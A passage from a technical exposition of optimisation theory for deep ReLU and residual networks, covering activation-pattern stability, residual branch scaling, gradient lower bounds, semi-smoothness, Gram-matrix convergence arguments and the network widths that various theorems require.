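$$g_\ell-g_\ell^{(0)}=\sum_{a=1}^{\ell}P_{\ell,a}\Big(W_a'h_{a-1}+W_a^{(0)}\big(D_{a-1}-D_{a-1}^{(0)}\big)g_{a-1}\Big),$$

where $P_{\ell,a}=W_\ell^{(0)}D_{\ell-1}^{(0)}\cdots W_{a+1}^{(0)}D_a^{(0)}$. These products contain only starting weights and starting patterns, so the $O(\sqrt L)$ bound covers each of them as a whole and no constants pile up.

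The terms with $W_a'$ are the direct effect of moving the weights. Each has length $O(\sqrt L\,\tau)$, and together they contribute $O(\tau L^{3/2})$.

The remaining terms come from sign changes in earlier layers. By the induction hypothesis, the flipped units in layer $a-1$ form a sparse vector of length at most $O(\tau L^{3/2})$. Random weights spread this vector over many units in the layers above. The result is the sum of two vectors. One is about $L^{1/2}\tau^{1/3}\log m$ times as long as the sparse vector, and the other has only tiny entries. Summed over the layers, the first kind has length at most $O(\tau^{4/3}L^3\log m)$, and the second has entries of at most $O(\tau L^{5/2}\sqrt{\log m}/\sqrt m)$.

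The length $\tau^{4/3}L^3\log m$ is small compared with the direct effect $\tau L^{3/2}$ when $\tau$ is well below $1/(L^{9/2}\log^3m)$, which explains the condition on the radius. The flips then at most double the constant in the direct bound, and the same doubled constant works for every layer. Substituting the two parts into the single-layer count $m\rho^{2/3}+\kappa m^{3/2}$ bounds the flips in layer $\ell$, and the argument moves on to the next layer. The induction is double because it proves the bounds on the states and the flips together at each layer.

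For a network with ten layers and a width of a million, the condition on $\tau$ requires it to be at most about $10^{-8}$, even if the unspecified constant is 1. At that radius, the bound allows about 46 flips per layer, ignoring constants. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song attribute most of their large polynomial factors to the worst-case treatment of the ReLU's kink, and expect much better bounds for smooth activations.

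### Residual blocks at scale 1/L

With skip connections, the matrix that carries a change through a block is $D(I+\theta W)$ instead of $DW$. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song study blocks of the form $\sigma(h+\theta Wh)$, followed by one ordinary layer. A pattern matrix never lengthens a vector, so at initialisation

$$\|D_b(I+\theta W_b)\cdots D_a(I+\theta W_a)\|_2\le(1+2.83\,\theta)^L\le e^{2.83\,\theta L}.$$

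With $\theta=1/L$, the bound is 17 at any depth. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song choose $\theta=1/\Omega(L\log m)$, with a constant that lowers the bound to 1.01. For 100 blocks, this calculation gives a bound of 1.01 when $\theta$ is about $3.5\times10^{-5}$.

The bound depends on the weights only through their spectral norms. It holds for any patterns, even ones an adversary picks after seeing all the weights, so the delicate argument about products of random layers is unnecessary. It also covers the backward pass, because gradients reach the lower blocks through the transposes of the same products.

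The recursion for the hidden states now works without any double induction:

$$\Delta_\ell\le\Big(1+\frac1{10L}\Big)\Delta_{\ell-1}+O(\theta\tau).$$

Over $L$ blocks, the factors in brackets multiply to at most $e^{0.1}\approx1.11$, and the added terms sum to $O(L\theta\tau)$, which is at most $O(\tau)$. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song give $O(\theta\tau)$, but this omits the sum over blocks.

The omission also affects their count of sign changes. In a block $\sigma(h+\theta Wh)$, a unit whose value is 0 receives only the branch term $\theta(Wh)_j$, which is of order $\theta/\sqrt m$. A small move can flip such a unit, so the number of flips depends on the length of the move divided by $\theta$, which is $L\tau$. The single-layer argument then gives $O(m(L\tau)^{2/3})$ flips instead of the printed $O(m\tau^{2/3})$. This bound is still polynomial in the depth, as the convergence proof requires.

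The states must also not shrink to zero, which needs a proof when the ReLU is applied outside the sum. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song track a group of at least $m/4$ units that start with values of at least $0.6/\sqrt m$. In each block, at most a fraction $1/(10L)$ of the group drops out, and the values of the rest fall by at most $1/(10L\sqrt m)$. After the last block, enough units remain to give the state a length of at least 0.22.

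Frei and colleagues place the ReLU inside the branch, as in $h+\theta\sigma(Wh)$. The first state has no negative entries and each block adds a non-negative vector, so the length of the hidden state never decreases, which immediately gives the lower bound. With $\theta=1/\Omega(L)$, they prove that the lengths of all hidden states lie between two constants and that the spectral norms of all products of blocks stay below a constant. Neither bound grows with depth, whereas the corresponding bounds for plain networks contain powers of $L$. Both hold simultaneously for every input of length 1 if the width is at least of order $d\log(mL/q)$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

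Their block also avoids the problem of units near zero, because whether a unit is on depends only on $Wh$, without the factor $\theta$. The inputs $Wh$ move by $O(\tau)$ in total, so the single-layer lemma gives $O(m\tau^{2/3})$ flips in every block, regardless of depth.

### Why random weights allow 1/√L

With a branch scale of $1/L$, the random branches of 100 blocks together move the hidden state by only about 14% of its length at initialisation, and a deeper network moves it even less. A larger scale would let the branches contribute more, but it would make the worst-case bound too large. At $\theta=1/\sqrt L$, that bound grows like $e^{2.83\sqrt L}$.

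The linear case, $h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\theta W_\ell h_{\ell-1}$, shows what random weights really do:

$$\|h_\ell\|^2=\|h_{\ell-1}\|^2+2\theta\,\langle h_{\ell-1},W_\ell h_{\ell-1}\rangle+\theta^2\|W_\ell h_{\ell-1}\|^2 .$$

At initialisation $W_\ell$ is independent of $h_{\ell-1}$, so the middle term is as likely to be positive as negative and averages to zero. The last term averages to $2\theta^2\|h_{\ell-1}\|^2$ because the entries of $W_\ell$ have variance $2/m$. The expected squared length therefore grows by a factor of exactly $1+2\theta^2$ per block, and $(1+2\theta^2)^L\approx e^{2\theta^2L}$ stays bounded as long as $\theta$ is of order $1/\sqrt L$.

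| Branch scale $\theta$, 100 blocks | Expected growth of squared length | Worst-case bound on the same growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 ($=1/L$) | 1.02 | 265 |
| 0.1 ($=1/\sqrt L$) | 7.2 | $4\times10^{21}$ |
| 0.3 | $1.5\times10^7$ | $2\times10^{53}$ |

Independent random blocks almost never reach the worst-case bound, because that would require the vector leaving each block to point in exactly the direction that the next block stretches most. Their contributions point in unrelated directions and add up like the steps of a random walk, so 100 steps of length 0.1 typically cover a distance of about 1 instead of 10.

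Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound for ReLU networks with blocks $\sigma(h+\theta Wh)$. For a fixed starting vector, they bound the logarithm of the squared length by a sum over blocks, using the expansion of $\|h+\theta Wh\|^2$ divided by $\|h\|^2$. The middle terms of the expansion add up to a martingale, a sum in which each new term has mean zero given the earlier ones. Its variance after $L$ blocks is $8\theta^2L/m$. The last terms add up to about $2\theta^2L$.

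At $\theta=1/\sqrt L$ and a width of a million, the martingale part has a standard deviation of 0.003. To control the spectral norm, the bound must hold for all vectors at once, which requires a net with exponentially many points in $m$. The bound fails at each point with probability at most about $e^{-\Omega(m/(\theta^2L))}$, which is small enough for a union bound over the net if $\theta^2L$ is below a suitable constant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that for $\theta\le1/\Omega(\sqrt L)$, the products of blocks have spectral norm at most $1+c$ for a small constant $c$, and the hidden states have lengths between $1-c$ and $1+c$.

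They also prove that the scale cannot be much larger. If $\theta\ge L^{-1/2+c}$ for some $c>0$, the expected squared length of the last hidden state exceeds $L^{2c}$. The ReLU does not prevent this growth. Suppose a unit has value $a\ge0$ and the branch adds $z$ or $-z$ with equal probability. The average of $\sigma(a\pm z)^2$ is $a^2+z^2$ if $|z|\le a$ and $\tfrac12(a+|z|)^2$ otherwise, which is at least $a^2+\tfrac12z^2$ in both cases. Summed over the units, this makes the expected squared length grow by a factor between $1+\theta^2$ and $1+2\theta^2$ per block. Over $L$ blocks, the factor is at least about $e^{\theta^2L}$ for small $\theta$, which is much larger than $L^{2c}$.

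Zhang and colleagues tested three scales on MNIST, with networks of width 128 and 3 to 1,000 layers. With $\theta=1/L$ and $\theta=1/\sqrt L$, SGD trained the networks at every depth, and depth had little effect on training speed. With $\theta=L^{-1/4}$, the training loss exploded at 30 or more layers. At 30 layers, the expected squared length grows by a factor of between roughly $10^2$ and $10^4$ before training starts, according to the calculation above.

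Whether the larger scale works depends on where the ReLU is placed. In Frei and colleagues' block, $h+\theta\sigma(Wh)$, the branch's output has no negative entries, so contributions from different blocks cannot cancel. The expected average entry of the hidden state grows by a factor of at least $1+\theta/\sqrt\pi$ per block. With 100 blocks and $\theta=0.1$, the length of the hidden state grows more than a hundredfold. This block therefore needs a scale of about $1/L$, unless another random matrix after the ReLU gives the branch random signs again.

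### What training changes

The changes that training makes to different blocks are not independent, because the gradient for each block depends on the state that the earlier blocks produce and on the error that comes back through the later ones. All the updates can therefore push in the same direction, and a proof has to allow for them adding up without any cancellation.

Suppose training adds to every $W_\ell$ a matrix that multiplies the current hidden state by 0.5. In a linear network with 100 blocks and $\theta=0.1$, these changes alone would multiply the hidden state's length by $1.05^{100}\approx131$. If the added matrices are ten times smaller, the factor is only $1.005^{100}\approx1.6$.

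Zhang and colleagues therefore let the weights in the residual blocks move by at most $\theta\tau$ instead of $\tau$. This fits gradient descent, since the gradient for these weights contains a factor $\theta$. The block multiplies any change in its weights by another factor $\theta$, so the effect of the change is at most $\theta^2\tau$. For $\theta\le1/\sqrt L$ this is at most $\tau/L$, so the sum of $L$ such effects stays bounded even if they all point in the same direction. The random part of each branch can thus be as large as $1/\sqrt L$, while the trained part has to be of order $1/L$.

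Under this restriction their bounds are

$$\|h_\ell-h_\ell^{(0)}\|\le O(\theta^2L\tau),\qquad \|D_\ell-D_\ell^{(0)}\|_0\le O\big(m(\theta L\tau)^{2/3}\big)$$

for the residual blocks. At $\theta=1/\sqrt L$ the states move by $O(\tau)$ and the number of flips grows with depth like $L^{1/3}$. At $\theta=1/L$ the flip count does not depend on depth.

One step of this proof is less secure than its counterpart at scale $1/L$, a worst-case bound that holds for arbitrary patterns. The lemma on products of blocks assumes that each pattern is independent of the starting weights in later blocks. This is true at initialisation, but after training a pattern can depend on the starting weights of every block, because the updates do. Zhang and colleagues keep the independence assumption in their version of the lemma for trained weights, then apply that lemma to patterns that may not satisfy the assumption.

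### Width and depth limits during training

At scale $1/\sqrt L$, the infinite-width and infinite-depth limits commute at initialisation, meaning that the network's output approaches the same value whether the width grows first, the depth grows first, or both grow together. Hayou and Yang proved this in 2023, using the independence of the blocks.

Zhang and Hayou (2026) extend this to training in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*. Their blocks are $h+L^{-1/2}Wh$ with no activation function, and the entries of $W$ have variance $1/m$ instead of $2/m$, so the expected squared length grows by a factor of $(1+1/L)^L$, which approaches $e\approx2.72$. They divide the output by the width and use the same learning rate for every width and depth. With these choices, the hidden states still change appreciably during training at large width, unlike in the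 convergence proofs near initialisation.

After one step of gradient descent, block $\ell$ becomes

$$I+\frac1{\sqrt L}W_\ell^{(0)}-\frac{\gamma}{mL}\,b_\ell h_{\ell-1}^\top ,$$

where $b_\ell$ is the output weight vector carried back through the later blocks and $\gamma$ is the learning rate times the prediction error. The two scales from the stability bounds appear again, with $1/\sqrt L$ for the random part and $1/L$ for the trained part. As the depth grows, the random part turns into continuous noise, as in Brownian motion, and the trained part into a steady drift.

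With plain gradient descent, the limits commute only in a weak sense. After any fixed number of steps, the probability that the output differs from its limit by more than a given amount goes to zero. But at any fixed width, the expected square of the output after just one step goes to infinity as depth grows.

Very rare random initialisations cause this divergence. Zhang and Hayou consider the event that a particular diagonal entry of $W_\ell$ is unusually large and positive in every block, so that each block multiplies one coordinate by at least $1+1/(4m)$. The output and the gradient are then exponentially large in $L$. The first update makes every block exponentially large, and the square of the product of these $L$ blocks is at least about $e^{L^2/m}$. The event has a probability of at least about $e^{-L^2/(8m)}$ to leading order in $L$, so it is not rare enough to offset that growth.

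Gradient clipping removes the problem. It shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed limit, so the total change in the weights per step is bounded for every width and depth. With clipping, Zhang and Hayou prove that for any fixed number of steps $T$ the root-mean-square distance between the output and its limit is at most

$$C_T\big(m^{-1/2}+L^{-1/2}\big),$$

where $C_T$ does not depend on $m$ or $L$. The limits therefore commute in the stronger, mean-square sense as well. The rate in the width is the best possible, because the random output at initialisation is already of order $m^{-1/2}$. In their experiments the error from finite depth fell faster than the theorem guarantees, roughly like $1/L$.

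The theorem covers a fixed number of steps and does not show that the training loss reaches zero. It also applies only to linear networks, which have no activation patterns to control. Zhang and Hayou tested blocks of the form $h+L^{-1/2}W\phi(h)$ with five activation functions $\phi$, including the ReLU, over ten training steps. The outputs for different ratios of width to depth again approached a common value as the networks grew, but no proof yet covers these cases.

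## From stable activation patterns to zero training loss

Suppose the training set is fixed and has $n$ inputs $x_i$ of length 1, with any two of them at least $\delta$ apart. To keep the formulas short, let the network have a single output, so its error on example $i$ is the number $r_i=f_W(x_i)-y_i$. The training loss is the sum

$$F(W)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2 .$$

If the weights stay within radius $\tau$ of initialisation, which needs a separate proof, there are two ways to show that the loss goes to zero. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song prove that the gradient is large whenever the loss is large. Du and colleagues instead follow the network's predictions on the $n$ examples from step to step.

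### Why the examples' gradients do not cancel

Gradient descent can only stall where the gradient is close to zero. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song draw the output weights $B$ from a standard normal distribution and consider all weights within a radius $\tau$ of order $\delta^{3/2}/(n^{9/2}L^6\log^3m)$. With high probability, all of them satisfy

$$c\,\frac{\delta m}{n^2}\,F(W)\;\le\;\|\nabla F(W)\|_F^2\;\le\;C\,Lnm\,F(W)$$

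for some constants $c$ and $C$. The lower bound rules out local minima and saddle points with positive loss inside this ball. Optimisation theorists call it a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.

The upper bound follows quickly from the stability of the hidden states. The lower bound is harder because the gradients of different examples can cancel. In the last hidden layer, the gradient for the weights of unit $j$ is

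$$\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,B_j\,\mathbf 1[\text{unit } j \text{ is on for } x_i]\;h_i ,$$

where $h_i$ is the state that enters the layer. If two inputs are identical but have targets 1 and −1, a network that outputs 0 for both has errors −1 and 1, and their terms cancel exactly. If the inputs are merely close, the terms nearly cancel.

The proof therefore first shows that separate inputs stay separate inside the network. If $\delta$ is at most a small constant times $1/L$, the component of one example's state perpendicular to another's has length at least $\delta/2$ in every layer.

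The next step adapts an idea from Li and Liang's work on two-layer networks. Let $x_*$ be the example with the largest error. The step uses units that are close to switching on or off for $x_*$ but clearly on or off for every other example, meaning that the unit's input is within $\delta/(10n\sqrt m)$ of zero for $x_*$ and at least $\delta/(4n\sqrt m)$ from zero for the others. A random unit meets the first condition with probability at least $\delta/(25n)$. Because the states are separated, the unit's input for each other example still has an independent random part, so the probability that this input is too close to zero is below $0.3/n$. Most units that meet the first condition therefore meet the second, and at least a fraction $\delta/(40n)$ of the layer meets both.

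A tiny change in the random weights can switch such a unit on or off for $x_*$ without affecting its state for any other example. The proof splits the random weights into a main part and a much smaller independent part. Once the main part is fixed, the other examples contribute a fixed vector $S$ to the unit's gradient. The small part then determines whether $x_*$ adds nothing or adds the vector $u=r_*B_jh_*$, with equal probability. Since $S$ and $S+u$ differ by $u$, at least one of them has length at least $\|u\|/2$, whatever $S$ is. This random choice occurs independently for about $\delta m/n$ units, so the squared gradient is at least of order $(\delta m/n)\,r_*^2$. The largest squared error, $r_*^2$, is at least $2F/n$, which gives the lower bound.

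With 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.1$, the guaranteed fraction is 2.5 units in a million, so a layer must be very wide to reliably contain many such units.

The actual errors $r_i$ depend on the same random weights, so the proof treats them as an arbitrary vector $r$. The bound holds for each fixed $r$ with failure probability $e^{-\Omega(\delta m/n)}$, and a net argument extends it to all $n$-dimensional vectors.

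Coupling extends the gradient lower bound from the initial weights to the trained ones. For a given $r$, the gradient at initialisation is at least of order $\sqrt{\delta m}\,\|r\|/n$. With $r$ fixed, moving the weights by up to $\tau$ changes the gradient by at most about $\tau^{1/3}L^2\sqrt{nm\log m}\,\|r\|$. Ignoring logarithms, this change is smaller than the lower bound if $\tau$ is below about $\delta^{3/2}/(n^{9/2}L^6)$, which explains the radius in the theorem.

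The argument uses only the last hidden layer. In the residual networks of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, and of Zhang and colleagues, this layer has no skip connection, so the same argument applies once the states entering it are known to be separate.

### Semi-smoothness

A large gradient does not guarantee that a step of finite length lowers the loss. If the loss is smooth, its value after a step $V$ is at most the linear prediction $F(W)+\langle\nabla F(W),V\rangle$ plus a constant times $\|V\|^2$. This bound fails for a single ReLU unit with target −1, whose loss $\tfrac12(\sigma(w)+1)^2$ has slope zero for $w<0$. Moving $w$ from −0.01 to 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.01. Moving it half as far, from −0.005 to 0.005, roughly halves the rise but cuts the quadratic term to a quarter, so no constant makes the bound hold for all small steps.

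Allen-Zhu, Li and Song prove a weaker inequality, which they call semi-smoothness. For all $W$ within $\tau$ of initialisation and all steps $V$ of spectral norm at most $\tau$,

$$F(W+V)\le F(W)+\langle\nabla F(W),V\rangle+C_1\,\tau^{1/3}L^2\sqrt{nm\log m}\,\sqrt{F(W)}\,\|V\|_2+C_2\,nL^2m\,\|V\|_2^2 .$$

The first two terms on the right are the linear prediction. The last term would also appear for a smooth network. A step $V$ moves each output by at most about $L\sqrt m\,\|V\|_2$, and the loss sums the squares of these movements over $n$ examples.

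The term with $\sqrt{F(W)}$ comes from the ReLU's kink at zero. Any change in a ReLU's output can be written as $\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)=s\,(a-b)$, where $s$ is 1 if both inputs are positive, 0 if both are negative, and between 0 and 1 if the unit switches. For example, when the input rises from −0.1 to 0.3, the output rises by 0.3, so $s=0.75$. The true change in the network's output therefore has the same form as the change predicted from the gradient, except for the factors $s$ at units that switch and for changes in the hidden states, which add to the quadratic term.

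The weights before and after the step are both close to initialisation, so at most about $m\tau^{2/3}L$ units in each layer switch between active and inactive. The bound for sparse vectors then limits the error in each predicted output to about $\tau^{1/3}L^2\sqrt{m\log m}\,\|V\|_2$. The loss multiplies this error by $|r_i|$, and the sum of the $|r_i|$ is at most $\sqrt{2nF}$.

A shorter step doesn't make the kink term negligible relative to the linear term, because both shrink in proportion to $\|V\|_2$. Instead, $\tau$ has to be small, which requires a wider network. Without the factor $\sqrt F$ in the kink term, training could stall at a positive loss.

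### A fixed fraction of the loss at every step

For gradient descent, $V=-\eta\nabla F(W_t)$. Substituting this into the semi-smoothness inequality and using the gradient bounds gives

$$F(W_{t+1})\le\Big(1-c\,\frac{\eta\delta m}{n^2}+C_1\,\eta nmL^2\tau^{1/3}\sqrt{\log m}+C_2\,\eta^2n^2L^2m^2\Big)F(W_t),$$

with new constants. The first correction is the guaranteed progress, and the other two work against it. The quadratic term is small enough if the learning rate $\eta$ is of order $\delta/(n^4L^2m)$. The kink term is small enough if

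$$\tau\le c\,\frac{\delta^3}{n^9L^6\log^{3/2}m}.$$

Each step then removes at least a fraction of order $\delta^2/(n^6L^2)$ of the remaining loss. The loss therefore converges linearly, meaning that it shrinks at least exponentially with the number of steps.

The condition on $\tau$ also determines the width. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song show that the weights travel at most about $n^3\log m/(\delta\sqrt m)$ from their starting values. Requiring this to be below the permitted $\tau$ gives their theorem for plain networks. If

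$$m\ge C\,\frac{n^{24}L^{12}\log^5m}{\delta^8},$$

then with probability at least $1-e^{-\Omega(\log^2m)}$, gradient descent reaches a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ after about

$$T=\frac{n^6L^2}{\delta^2}\,\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

steps. The radius in the gradient bound alone would require a width of only about $n^{15}L^{12}/\delta^5$. The kink term in semi-smoothness accounts for the rest. Even so, both widths are far beyond those of any real network when $n$ is large.

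Their theorem for residual networks has the same form, but the exponents in the polynomials are unspecified. Zhang and colleagues give explicit exponents for gradient descent on residual networks with branch scale $\theta$ up to order $1/(\sqrt L\log m)$. Ignoring logarithms, a width of

$$\max\Big\{L,\;\frac{n^{24}\max\{(\theta L)^{14},1\}}{\delta^8}\Big\}$$

is enough, and the number of steps is about $(n^6/\delta^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, without any factor of $L$. The factor $\theta$ in the residual blocks' gradients keeps their contributions from adding up. With $\theta$ of order $1/(L\log m)$, the width depends on depth only through the condition $m\ge L$. At the larger scale $1/(\sqrt L\log m)$ it grows like $L^7$, and the proof relies on the less secure stability bound for trained weights.

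The method also covers other losses. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, gradient descent classifies every training example correctly within $\mathrm{poly}(n,L)/\delta^2$ steps. A total loss below ¼ is enough, because the network then gives each correct label a probability of at least about 78%.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song also plotted the loss around the path of SGD in real image classifiers, including residual networks with 32 and 110 layers, along the gradient and the direction of most negative curvature. The gradient direction still lowered the loss enough, even though training often takes the weights beyond the theoretical radius. The plots show only two directions at a few points in training, so they support the general picture but do not test the inequalities.

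### Why SGD can converge just as fast

SGD usually converges more slowly than this, even on convex problems. For instance, the average of the two losses $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$ is lowest at $w=0$, but if SGD reaches that point, the next example moves it away by $\eta$ in one direction or the other. It can only converge if the learning rate shrinks.

Suppose two training examples have losses $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $2(w-1)^2$, which are both lowest at $w=1$. Each SGD step multiplies the distance to 1 by either $1-\eta$ or $1-4\eta$, so SGD converges linearly at a fixed learning rate. An over-parameterised network is similar because one set of weights fits every example. Each example's gradient shrinks with its error, so the noise from picking examples at random disappears as the loss goes to zero.

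In their SGD analysis, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song draw a random batch of $b$ examples at each step and rescale the batch gradient so that its expectation is the full gradient. The rescaled gradient's expected squared norm is at most of order $nmF$, the same bound as for the full gradient, so the expected loss falls by a fixed fraction per step.

A single unlucky batch can still raise the loss. The proof therefore follows $\log F$, which falls on average by at least a constant times $\eta\delta m/n^2$ per step but can rise by up to about $\eta Lmn^{3/2}/\sqrt b$. Over $t$ steps the average fall adds up in proportion to $t$, while by martingale concentration the random deviations grow only like $\sqrt t$. The fall dominates once $t$ exceeds about $n^7L^2\log^2m/(b\delta^2)$. The full theorem gives

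$$T=\frac{n^7L^2\log^2m}{b\,\delta^2}\,\log\frac{n\log m}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, up to a constant. Since each step uses $b$ examples, SGD computes about $n^7L^2/\delta^2$ gradients of single examples for each factor by which the loss falls, whatever the batch size. Ignoring logarithms, that is the same as for full gradient descent.

The required width has $b$ in the denominator in the theorem but in the numerator in the proof. The proof's own bound on the distance travelled is $n^{3.5}\log m/(\delta\sqrt{bm})$. Substituting this into the condition on $\tau$ gives a width of about $n^{25}L^{12}/(b\delta^8)$, which matches the theorem.

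### Following the predictions with a Gram matrix

Du and colleagues start from the vector of errors $r=(r_1,\dots,r_n)$. A gradient step on the weights changes this vector by

$$r_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta\,G_t)\,r_t,\qquad (G_t)_{ij}=\langle\nabla_Wf_{W_t}(x_i),\,\nabla_Wf_{W_t}(x_j)\rangle .$$

The $n\times n$ matrix $G_t$ is a Gram matrix, meaning a matrix of inner products. At initialisation it is the neural tangent kernel evaluated on the training inputs. Its entry $(i,j)$ measures how much a step that corrects example $j$ also changes the prediction for example $i$.

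If $G_t$ were constant, the errors would shrink at a rate set by its smallest eigenvalue. Consider two examples with

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. Each step multiplies the error that both examples share by $1-1.9\eta$ and the difference between their errors by $1-0.1\eta$, so the difference shrinks more slowly. As the inputs become more alike, the smaller eigenvalue approaches zero and the network needs more steps to learn different outputs for them.

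The same difficulty appears in the gradient bound, because

$$\|\nabla F\|_F^2=r^\top G\,r\ge2\,\lambda_{\min}(G)\,F .$$

A positive smallest eigenvalue thus implies that the gradient is large whenever the loss is. Conversely, the gradient bound implies a positive smallest eigenvalue if it holds for every vector $r$, as it does in the proof of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song. For their ReLU networks, the bound gives $\lambda_{\min}(G)\ge c\,\delta m/n^2$.

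Du and colleagues use only the part of $G_t$ that comes from the last hidden layer. The other layers add positive semi-definite matrices, which cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue. As the width grows, the last layer's part at initialisation approaches a matrix $K$ that depends on the inputs, the architecture and the activation function but not on the random weights. Du and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $K$ is positive unless the training data are degenerate. The last layer's part stays close to $K$ during training because the weights change very little.

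Their residual blocks have the form $h+\theta\sigma(Wh)$ with $\theta$ of order $1/L$, and they train all the layers. The theorem requires a width of at least a constant times

$$\max\left\{\frac{n^4}{\lambda^4L^6},\;\frac{n^2}{\lambda^2L^2},\;\frac nq,\;\frac{n^2\log(Ln/q)}{\lambda^2}\right\}.$$

With a learning rate of order $\lambda L^2/n^2$, gradient descent then satisfies, with probability at least $1-q$,

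$$F(W_t)\le\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda}2\Big)^tF(W_0)\qquad\text{for all }t .$$

The first two terms in the width keep the Gram matrix stable during training. The third keeps the hidden states at their normal length at initialisation, and the fourth brings the initial Gram matrix close to $K$. Because of the term $n/q$, making failure ten times less likely can require ten times the width, whereas in Allen-Zhu, Li and Song's result the failure probability falls faster than any power of the width.

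The powers of $L$ don't show the full dependence on depth, because $K$ also contains a factor $1/L^2$ from the branch scale. If we write $\lambda=\lambda'/L^2$, the first term becomes $n^4L^2/\lambda'^4$, which matches the $n^4L^2$ that Du and colleagues quote. But the fourth becomes $n^2L^4/\lambda'^2$ up to a logarithm, which is larger when $L>n/\lambda'$. Reducing the loss by a constant factor then takes about $n^2L^2/\lambda'^2$ steps, rather than the $n^2$ they quote.

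The theorem requires a smooth activation function, such as softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$. The gradient then changes in proportion to how far the weights move, without the cube root that comes from sign changes, which is a large part of why the power of $n$ is so much lower. The proof also covers only the squared loss and full gradient descent, though Du and colleagues expected it to extend to SGD.

### Do residual networks have an exponential advantage?

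For plain networks, Du and colleagues obtained a required width of $2^{O(L)}n^4/\lambda^4$ plus smaller terms. Their bound for residual networks is polynomial, so they concluded that skip connections improve the dependence on depth exponentially. Errors in the Gram matrix behave like the changes in the hidden states. In their analysis, these errors can grow by a constant factor per layer in a plain network, while skip connections at scale $1/L$ keep the total growth bounded.

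Allen-Zhu, Li and Song replied that ReLU networks show no such exponential gap, since they had proved polynomial bounds for both architectures. They also objected that Du and colleagues had shown only that $\lambda$ is positive. Since $\lambda$ depends on both $n$ and $L$, a width polynomial in $1/\lambda$ would not be polynomial in $n$ and $L$ if $\lambda$ were exponentially small.

Du and colleagues concede in a footnote that plain networks need not depend exponentially on depth, and that ReLU with careful initialisation may avoid this dependence. They also state that $1/\lambda$ does not grow exponentially with depth for residual networks. They mainly counter that the number of examples matters more than depth. VGG, a plain image classifier, has about 16 layers, while ImageNet has about a million images. For these values, ignoring $\delta$ and $\lambda$, $n^4\,2^{cL}$ is smaller than $n^{24}L^{12}$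 when $c$ is below about 28.

They also pointed out that the first version of the other theorem required a larger width for a smaller target error $\varepsilon$, so it did not guarantee that a network of fixed width would converge to zero loss. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song later removed this dependence with a small change to the proof.

For ReLU networks, the reply is right about the exponential gap. A polynomial width is enough for plain networks, and the gradient bound gives an explicit lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. For smooth activations, an exponential width is sufficient, but neither group proved that plain networks need it. The results of Zhang and colleagues are compatible with a smaller advantage for residual networks, since their sufficient width has almost no dependence on depth for residual networks at scale $1/L$, compared with $L^{12}$ for plain networks. Because neither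 width is shown to be necessary, this comparison does not show that plain networks are harder to train.

### How wide the networks must be

Gulcu (2019), in *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks*, compiled the widths required by earlier theorems and added a bound that grows linearly with $n$. The proof uses the Gram matrix of the first layer instead of the last. The first layer has no $1/L$ factor, so the smallest eigenvalue does not shrink with depth. The result holds for smooth activations and full-batch gradient descent, and it assumes that the matrix of derivatives of all $n$ outputs has full rank.

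Gulcu's theorem requires a width of order $n/\lambda_X$, where $\lambda_X$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the first layer's Gram matrix at infinite width. If two inputs are at distance $\delta$, then $\lambda_X$ is at most of order $\delta^2$. So if the closest inputs get closer together as $n$ grows, the required width grows faster than $n$.

Gulcu's compilation leaves out the separation and the eigenvalues. With these restored, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the sufficient widths are:

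| Theorem | Architecture | Activation | Algorithm | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu, Li and Song | Plain | ReLU | Gradient descent | $n^{24}L^{12}/\delta^8$ |
| Allen-Zhu, Li and Song | Residual, $\theta\approx1/L$ | ReLU | Gradient descent, SGD | Polynomial in $n$, $L$, $1/\delta$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Residual, $\theta\approx1/L$ | ReLU | Gradient descent | $\max\{L,\,n^{24}/\delta^8\}$ |
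| Zhang and colleagues | Residual, $\theta\approx1/\sqrt L$ | ReLU | Gradient descent | $n^{24}L^7/\delta^8$ |
| Du and colleagues | Plain | Smooth | Gradient descent | $2^{O(L)}\max\{n^4/\lambda^4,\,n/q\}$ |
| Du and colleagues | Residual, $\theta\approx1/L$ | Smooth | Gradient descent | $\max\{n^4L^2/\lambda'^4,\,n^2L^4/\lambda'^2,\,n/q\}$ |
| Gulcu | Residual, $\theta\approx1/L$ | Smooth | Gradient descent | $n/\lambda_X$ |

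The eigenvalues $\lambda$, $\lambda'$ and $\lambda_X$ belong to different matrices, and none can be converted directly into $\delta$, so the rows for smooth activations are not directly comparable with those for ReLU. All these theorems date from 2018 and 2019. In 2026 Wang still described the width that convergence proofs near initialisation typically require as a high-order polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of the angle between inputs.

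## The SGD proof for a three-layer residual network

The proofs for a fixed training set allow arbitrary labels, so the width they require grows with the number of examples. Allen-Zhu and Li assume instead that a function of limited complexity produces the labels, and they count how many examples SGD needs to learn it. The required width depends on the function's complexity. Their proof shows that SGD keeps approaching a comparator, a good set of weights near initialisation, until the error is small.

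### The network and the target function

The network has two hidden layers of $m$ ReLU units each, with a skip connection around the second one:

$$\mathrm{out}(x)=A\big(h+\sigma(Uh+b_2)\big),\qquad h=\sigma(Wx+b_1).$$

Allen-Zhu and Li write the $m\times m$ matrix $U$ as a product $VA$, where $A$ is the output matrix. The second hidden layer then receives only the $k$ numbers $Ah$, where $k$ is the number of outputs. Appending a 1 to each layer's input turns the biases into ordinary weights. The network becomes

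$$\mathrm{out}_1(x)=A\,\sigma\big((W^{(0)}+W)(x,1)\big),$$

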